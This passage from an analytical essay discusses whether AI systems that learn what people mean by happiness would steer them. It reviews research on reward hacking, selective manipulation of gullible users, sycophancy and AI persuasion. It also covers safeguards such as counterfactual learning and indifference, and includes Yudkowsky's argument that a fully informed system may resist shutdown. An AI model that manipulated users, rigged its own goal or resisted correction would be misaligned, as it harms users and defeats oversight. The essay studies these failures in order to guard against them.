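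In another setting, which resembled therapy, some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drug use and rewarded the model for giving it. The researchers then made only 2% of the users exploitable in this way and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a care home checked its system's conversations with 50 neighbours, 49 of them might show nothing wrong.

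Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer. Still, a system whose whole purpose is to make people happy could easily produce such justifications, and its supervisors might find them hard to reject.

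To fix the problem, the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model being trained from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced its harmful therapy advice, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

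All the users in the study were simulated, and some were unrealistic. In one setting, simulated users who followed advice to try something harmful were always pleased afterwards. The models are also old and small, though the same pattern appeared in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that training for approval can produce selective manipulation when some users reward it, but it can't show how many real users would reward manipulation.

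### What happens with real users

Meta used a milder version of this training on its own chatbot. Users can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict these hearts and then trained the chatbot partly to earn them. They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

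In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts when hearts had a small weight in the training and 28% more when the weight was larger. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Training too hard for hearts also produced a chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly.

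This is a small, real example of the problem with clicks and smiles described earlier. Hearts tracked satisfaction until a system began optimizing for them. The case shows that a signal of happiness can rise by more than a quarter while other measures of quality get worse, though it isn't evidence that the chatbot manipulated anyone's values.

People may also approve of being steered. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data from users who rated their conversations, exchanges with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

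Some of these conversations involved the kind of judgement that a question about happiness requires. Claude sometimes told users that a person in their life was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they themselves valued. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may simply like deferring to somebody else, which isn't always bad for them. Their data can't show what caused the higher ratings. A care home that asked its neighbours to rate the system's questions could still find that the most leading questions got the highest ratings.

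*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers an explanation for part of this. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The paper proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies, and it traces this imbalance to the people who supplied the preferences. A system trained this way might lead Nora and Oscar each toward their own opinion, rather than both toward the easy reading. That would be a different fault from rigging, but the answers would still reveal less than they seemed to.

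### How far a conversation can move people

No study appears to have tested whether a system steers people when it asks them what happiness or welfare means. In the closest experiment, an AI assistant asked honest questions about everyday choices. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant. For the lock, it might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, when the task also required installation within a week. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

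People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss errors in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. The neighbours might check a plan for the woman with amnesia less carefully because the system had consulted them about her.

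People may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they assumed its position was fixed. The effect might be weaker when a system asks people what they mean, since it is supposed to change its position in response to their answers.

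AI systems that openly try to persuade people now do it better than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including world champion debaters, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. In a separate test, an AI increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, compared with what people gave after an unrelated chat.

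The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It seems to have come from the number of factual claims the AI could fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. A system has little room to persuade people this way in a one-line question about happiness, but much more in the fuller description of the case that people need to judge it fairly.

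The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for public debate but less so here, because a system that asks about happiness records the answer when it is given and may keep acting on it long after the person has returned to her old opinion.

Covert persuasion has had much weaker results. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

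Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them. One likely reason is that people can ignore a chatbot that argues about politics. The neighbours would find it harder to ignore the care home's system, because answering its questions is their job. The aim of a steered clarifying question would be hidden, as with the covert chatbot, but its subject would be explicit, as with the open one. People would also have fewer settled opinions to resist it with, because it would concern a kind of life they had never thought about. The political experiments therefore leave its likely effect quite uncertain.

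A system can also get the answer it prefers without persuading anyone, by choosing whom to ask. Suppose 40% of the neighbours think that contentment counts without memory. If an open conversation moved them as far as it moved people in the political experiment, the share would rise to 61%. Now suppose the system persuades nobody, but predicts each neighbour's view correctly 70% of the time and asks only those it expects to say yes. Out of every 100 neighbours, it would pick 28 of the 40 who would say yes and 18 of the 60 who would say no. About 61% of the people it asked would then say yes, and a study that measured only changes of opinion would find no influence.

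## Safeguards against steering and where they stop working

A system can steer people by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the questions, and any list of forbidden tricks will probably miss some. So researchers have mostly looked for ways to remove the system's reason to steer.

### A rule against predictable pushing

Armstrong's basic rule from the previous section is that the system's actions must not change the average probability it expects to give any reading. In *Cake, or death!*, he calls this "conservation of expected correctness". A system that obeyed the rule couldn't choose its goal by interviewing Nora, who thinks happiness is pleasure, instead of Oscar, who thinks it is a life going well. If it already knew what each of them would say, its probabilities would have to reflect both answers before it spoke to anyone.

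The chess-playing agent from the previous section manipulates its goal while obeying the rule. It reverses the goal before the coin toss so that it can score by losing, which leaves the average unchanged.

The care home could have the same problem. Suppose a draw will decide whether a musician or a family counsellor visits next month. The musician would score 10 for felt pleasure and 1 for how well the residents' lives are going, and the counsellor would score the reverse. Oscar is due to say what happiness means if the musician comes, and Nora if the counsellor comes. Before the draw, the system swaps their places on the rota.

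| Who visits | Reading that counts on the original rota | Score | Reading that counts after the swap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician | a life going well (Oscar) | 1 | felt pleasure (Nora) | 10 |
| Counsellor | felt pleasure (Nora) | 1 | a life going well (Oscar) | 10 |

Each reading has a 50% chance of counting on either rota, but the swap raises the system's score from 1 to 10 without helping any resident.

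Armstrong acknowledges in the title of *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* that the basic rule is too weak. His stricter rule, which must also hold given any fact the system might learn, would forbid both tricks. For example, it would forbid the swap because, given that the musician comes, the swap moves the chance that pleasure counts from 0 to 100%. But Armstrong didn't know how to build a system that obeyed the stricter rule, and he wondered whether it was too strong to be useful. Designers might have to limit the facts it covers, which could let some tricks back in. They might also want a new system to be eager to learn about its goal, but this would break the rule because the system would then avoid anyone likely to make it unlearn something.

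As the previous section described, any process that obeys the basic rule has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goals. This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Armstrong and colleagues work out the counterpart for a child whose parents might each say "banker" or "doctor". If both would say "banker", the counterpart's goal is one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's. In the care home, if Nora and Oscar would both say "pleasure", the system would lose points if the residents' lives went better, which is not what anyone means by happiness.

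### The answer people would have given

A stronger safeguard ties the goal to something the system can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. If designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can find out what it was but can't change it. If they tell it to maximise whatever will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. They could instead tell it to maximise what would have been there in an hour if they had never turned it on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

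This is counterfactual learning, and designers can apply it to any learning process. They pick a default way for the system to behave, then define the correct goal as the one the process would have reached if the system had followed the default:

P(R | world) = Σ P(h | default, world) × P(R | h)

Here R is a goal and h is one complete sequence of events. For each way the world might be, the formula adds up the goals that the original process would have learned, weighted by how likely each sequence was under the default. The formula does not include the system's real behaviour.

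In the care home, the default might be to post the neighbours a fixed questionnaire on 1 March and otherwise leave them alone. If the system sent a carer to win Oscar over to pleasure, his new opinion wouldn't count, because he wouldn't have held it under the default.

The comparison robot in the experiment described earlier used this method, and its default was to walk straight to its mother. It avoided the ordinary robot's failures, but the experiment also scored both robots against the mother's answer, so it couldn't show whether she was the right parent to ask.

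The comparison robot visited its mother only when it didn't know what she would say. A care home system that could predict the neighbours' answers would likewise have no reason to consult them. That would end the pointless interviews with Nora, but the neighbours might reasonably feel that somebody should have asked them. The system would also need accurate predictions, and simulated respondents have so far been a poor substitute for real ones.

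The method also requires designers to settle the rules in advance. If their questionnaire fails to mention that the woman with amnesia will forget her lunch, the correct goal becomes whatever people would have said in answer to a bad question. Letting the designers replace the questionnaire while the system is running gives the system a reason to influence the replacement, but preventing them from replacing it leaves them stuck with the kind of mistake that asking people was supposed to correct.

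The rules need definitions too. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a system told to learn by "asking a parent" needs to know what counts as asking and as a parent. In an earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong imagines a powerful system that replaces people with constructs that meet its programmed definition of a human and give answers that suit its goals. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky says that defining a true goal that the system can't affect would take a very mature system. Designers can more easily point an early system to an input field that the programmers fill in, but the system can affect that field.

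People left alone may have had no view about an unprecedented kind of life. If nobody had turned the system on, nobody would have made semi-sentient teddy bears or asked anyone about them, so the envelope would be empty. Designers could choose a default in which people are asked about the bears, but then the answer of someone like Edith, who makes up her mind while talking, would depend on the designers' wording. The method stops the system from exploiting a framing effect, but it doesn't determine which framing the designers should use.

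### Labelling questions as honest or manipulative

Armstrong's proposal for happiness relies more on teaching. People would give the system a set of questions and answers and label each as manipulative or not. The system would then prefer questions that resembled those labelled as not manipulative. This would be easier for the designers than writing a perfect definition, because people can often recognise a leading question without being able to define one.

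*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test for AI assistants, uses similar labels. It deducts 5 points if an assistant directly pressures a user to abandon a stated value, 4 if it tells the user to act against that value, and 3 if it uses subtle tactics, such as calling the value unpopular or raising counterarguments nobody asked for. These penalties protect values the user has already stated. Edith has never stated one about contentment without memory, so the assistant has nothing to contradict.

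People who write labels may also disagree. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, recommends that an AI sometimes raise a consideration that nobody asked about, as long as it does so openly. In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills could pass and would be popular with constituents. The AI answers, then says separately that a pandemic bill might matter enormously even though it meets neither criterion. Labellers might disagree about whether the AI is giving good advice or pushing an agenda.

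Even if each question were labelled perfectly, the system could still steer the result by choosing which honest question to ask. Suppose 20 questions about the woman with amnesia pass as honest, and the system predicts that the neighbours would answer yes to ten and no to the other ten. It could then get either answer by choosing a question from the corresponding ten. Designers could make it draw a question at random, but this would work only as long as the system couldn't influence which questions went into the pool.

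A system could steer people while they label examples of manipulation. Armstrong suggests that the system refine its idea of manipulation by proposing sample questions and asking people to judge them. He notes that it must choose the samples without manipulating anyone, which it is still learning to do. A weak system might manage this well enough, because its mistakes would be clumsy enough for people to notice. A system that can predict the labels could choose samples that lead people to the standard it prefers. For example, it might show them so many blatant manipulations that a slanted question looks fair by comparison.

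Adding another layer of labels, for honest ways of asking about honesty, would only move the problem up a level. Armstrong expects a system that keeps improving to become able to get either answer on almost any issue while asking only questions that pass all its tests for honesty. People could then teach it nothing more, because it would already know what they told it or know that a different question would have got the opposite answer.

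At that stage, he thinks, the system has to extend its concepts of happiness and of an honest question by itself. By then it should have learned how people like to extend their values, for instance by staying consistent, respecting individuals and drawing analogies with other things they care about. If these habits still allow several interpretations, it should act on a cautious mixture of them and accept that no further answer will settle the matter. He would also make it more cautious than its model of people implies, because he suspects that copying human caution would not be enough.

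It is hard to say how close any system is to this stage, but steering a group doesn't require accurate predictions about each member. A system that can predict which of two wordings will get more people to say yes can already determine the result much of the time.

### Paying the system not to care

Designers could instead let the system influence its goal but make sure it gains nothing by doing so. Armstrong introduces this idea, which he calls indifference, with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Somebody who wants the £10 to go to Oxfam could offer to give £9 to the malaria charity in return. The donor thinks £10 to Oxfam does as much good as £1 to the malaria charity, so the £9 exactly makes up the difference, and the donor has no reason to resist the change or to seek it.

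A designer can pay a system directly in points. When its goal changes from v to w, its score becomes:

w − E(w | the goal changes) + E(v | the goal stays the same)

The second term subtracts the system's expected score on the new goal, and the third adds the score it would have expected on the old one. Suppose the care home system currently aims for felt pleasure, with an expected score of 10, and Oscar's answer would switch it to a life going well, with an expected score of 1. If the switch happens, its expected total is 1 − 1 + 10 = 10, the same as if it doesn't. In the previous section, the system cancelled an outing to send a carer to Nora, who would choose pleasure. It would no longer do so, because losing the outing would lower its score for pleasure to 9.

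This removes the incentive to rig the answer, but also any incentive to learn what people mean. Designers have to add that second incentive separately, which upsets the balance, although Armstrong argues that they could at least estimate by how much. The formula also doesn't specify when a goal should change or what evidence should change it, so the system will follow whatever rule the designers choose, even a bad one.

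A system with no stake in its next goal has no preference between a fair questionnaire and a slanted one, so it will use the slanted one if that is slightly cheaper to print. Armstrong also points out that such a system would give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. If Oscar's answer were due tomorrow, the system might ruin a family's chance of reconciliation today to add a hundredth of a point of pleasure.

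A reader of the post worried that such a system would let a saboteur change its values as easily as its programmers could. Armstrong replied that the compensation would apply only to changes made in an approved way, such as through certain kinds of conversation with certain people, and that the system would resist any others. That answers the objection, but it again requires designers to define an approved conversation.

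### Counsel and manipulation

A clear definition of manipulation would make each of these safeguards easier to build. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion has open aims and must hold up when the person examines it. Researchers still disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

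In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, doubts that a clean definition exists. He argues that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so there is often no fixed goal for an adviser to serve or subvert. He thinks people ordinarily rely on an idea of free will, which treats a person's will as something that nothing else caused. If Bob lies to Ann about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act to Bob's will instead of hers. A system that understood people very well would see that everything Ann wants has causes, including the system's own remarks, and would have no obvious place to draw a line between her will and outside influence.

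People also tend to call influence they like "counsel" and influence they dislike "manipulation". Byrnes fears that a system with a strong goal of its own would do the same, gradually changing what people want while classing its behaviour as helpful advice.

One commenter replied that nobody needs a theory of free will to recognise deception. A system has deceived people if it gives them false or partial information that leads them to form false beliefs and act in a way that serves its aims. This definition covers the lie about the button well, but it helps less with a system that chooses between two honest questions, since every question leaves something out.

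Byrnes then considers defining manipulation as an adviser trying to affect what people end up wanting. He finds this close to the ordinary idea, and it would be a reason to use a system with no stake in the answer. But he rejects the definition because such a system would explain things badly. To teach people something unfamiliar, a system has to notice where they are confused, try another explanation and care whether it worked. Since people's desires depend on their beliefs, a system that works on their beliefs is also working on what they want.

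Suppose one neighbour keeps talking as if the woman with amnesia will look back fondly on her lunch. An indifferent system would describe the case once and record whatever the neighbour said. A better teacher would notice the mistake and correct it, even if that would probably change the neighbour's verdict.

Another commenter proposed that the system should try to make people understand the evidence and arguments without trying to affect their conclusion. This seems the most useful suggestion for questions about happiness, because designers can partly check people's understanding separately from their conclusions. Whatever the neighbour decides, she should be able to say what the woman will remember and why some people think it matters. But the system would still have to choose which arguments to explain, and a biased choice could leave the neighbour well informed about only one side.

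Another proposed safeguard is to check whether the outcome depends on the listener. If Nora and Oscar start with different values and the system leads both of them to favor pleasure, it has probably steered them. The test works less well for facts, since a good explanation of the woman's condition should lead both of them to the same belief.

Max Harms, whose work Byrnes discusses, proposed penalising the system, as a stopgap, for changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even a plain fact can change what a person wants. Harms replied that his penalty covers only changes to what people value for its own sake, not changes to their plans. The system may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there. It shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs and so change how much he cares about them, unless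 it is counteracting some other pressure on his values. He agreed that a series of true facts could warp a person's values, and said he worried about AI doing this. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said the distinction was too complicated to build into the kind of AI he works on.

Under Harms's distinction, the system could tell the neighbours that the woman will forget her lunch. The distinction is less helpful when they then decide whether contentment matters for its own sake even if it is forgotten. Edith has no settled value that the system could avoid influencing, so almost any full discussion will help to create one.

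Byrnes also criticised Jacob Cannell's proposal that AI should maximise people's empowerment, roughly their ability to achieve whatever they may come to want. Cannell replied that Byrnes had misread his argument, but agreed that manipulation was a difficulty, because an AI devoted to empowering people might find that manipulating them was the best way to increase their long-term potential. He added that every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, and that parents face a milder form of it with their children. The comparison seems fair, but children usually grow up and can then judge how their parents treated them. People may never understand enough to judge how they were treated by a system that understands them better than they understand themselves.

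### Which version of a person should count

If advice changes what people value, the system also has to decide whether to follow their old values or their new ones. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations shifted people's moral judgements for at least 14 days. The effects of political persuasion described earlier had mostly faded after several months, so these may fade too. But within two weeks, a system could take many actions based on an answer it had helped to create.

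*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this choice with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob gives the first step −100 points, but once converted he gives each later step +100. An AI that scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, while an AI that uses only his original opinion will leave him alone.

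Counting only a person's original opinion also has problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI meets him, the AI will keep him believing in them and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. The AI can even push people away from the values it is supposed to serve. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that counted only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

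Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | The system may change the person early on to earn better judgements later |
| The person's final judgement | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's original judgement | The person may stay stuck with it, or end up in a life they hate |
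| The judgements the person would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on these, and may still steer them |
| The judgement at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their judgements unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The judgement at each moment, if the system looks only one step ahead | The system is less capable, and can still profit from tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
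| One judgement that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every judgement the person could come to hold | The system may be able to do nothing |

Counterfactual learning is close to the fourth answer, so it has the same flaws. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be hard to say what doing nothing would mean. Once the care home's system has run for ten years, nobody can know what the neighbours would have thought without it.

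Under the last answer, which is the researchers' own, an AI may act only if every version of the person that could come to exist would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the plans that pass this test, it avoids any that it could improve for one version without making things worse for another. This permits helpful influence, such as teaching, as long as no version objects. But the original Bob and the converted Bob disagree so completely that the AI can do nothing for either. *Constructive Alignment* calls this a collapse into triviality and argues that designers need further assumptions about which changes are good.

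Mathematics alone is unlikely to supply those assumptions. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also fit a case where the influence seems welcome. If the example involved music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the AI to go ahead.

One response to Byrnes suggests asking people, before a change happens, whether they would trust it. Many people avoid heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard taking it as a legitimate way to revise their values. Asking beforehand is better than asking afterwards because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person is glad to have been brainwashed. Forethought's note would let an AI challenge how somebody sees a decision if they would thank it "either now or in hindsight", and the hindsight condition is open to the same objection.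 But L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that unfamiliar changes are difficult to judge in advance.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A nurse can encourage a reluctant patient to get out of bed without first deciding whether the patient's preferences today or next month have more authority. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary care, but nurses draw on experience that nobody has with a new kind of mind.

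### Whether the system should ever stop deferring

Armstrong wants a system to learn how to extend human values so that it can continue after people can no longer give useful advice. Others would prefer it to keep deferring to people. Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley has developed a well-known version of this approach, in which the system tries to satisfy human preferences but stays uncertain what they are. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, because they may have information it lacks.

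In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky objects that this reason disappears once the system expects to learn nothing more. Suppose the care home system can't tell whether people mean pleasure or a life going well, but believes the neighbours know. It expects to score 6 if it acts on its best guess and 7 if it hands control to the neighbours, so it would rather defer than guess. But it could also watch them for a month, work out which they mean and then take charge itself. It expects to score 9 that way, because it is better than they are at running a home. Once it has finished watching, it has no reason to hand over control. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even during the month, so that it is still running to act afterwards.

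Designers might try to keep the system uncertain about the correct reading, but if it could learn nothing about that reading from people's behaviour, it would have no reason to think they knew better. If it were sure that nothing could ever settle the question, it would average the remaining readings and pursue that average like any other fixed goal.

This matters mainly because the system could learn everything it can and still end up with the wrong reading, perhaps because none of the readings it considered included memory. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and might accept correction on that, but it is certain about the paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks a solution may need a system that treats its whole method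 of learning values as possibly flawed in a way that more learning wouldn't fix, but he doesn't know how to build one.

Under the OpenAI principle described earlier, a system should leave some decisions to people because the decisions are theirs, even if it can predict what they will decide. This reason to defer would not weaken as the system learned more. But designers would have to make it part of the system's goal, since it doesn't follow from uncertainty about what people want. It also protects people only if their decisions remain their own. A system that had spent years changing the neighbours' views could defer to them on everything and still get the answers it had steered them towards.

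Armstrong's alternative avoids relying on answers that the system can produce at will, but it leaves people with little protection if the system extends their values badly. At first the two approaches would look much the same, because he also wants the system to check with people while they can still teach it something. They differ once people no longer can, and somebody has to decide when that is. If the system decides, it may stop consulting people too early, and a system with a mistaken idea of happiness would have no way to notice the mistake. If people decide, they will probably have to rely on what the system tells them about itself.
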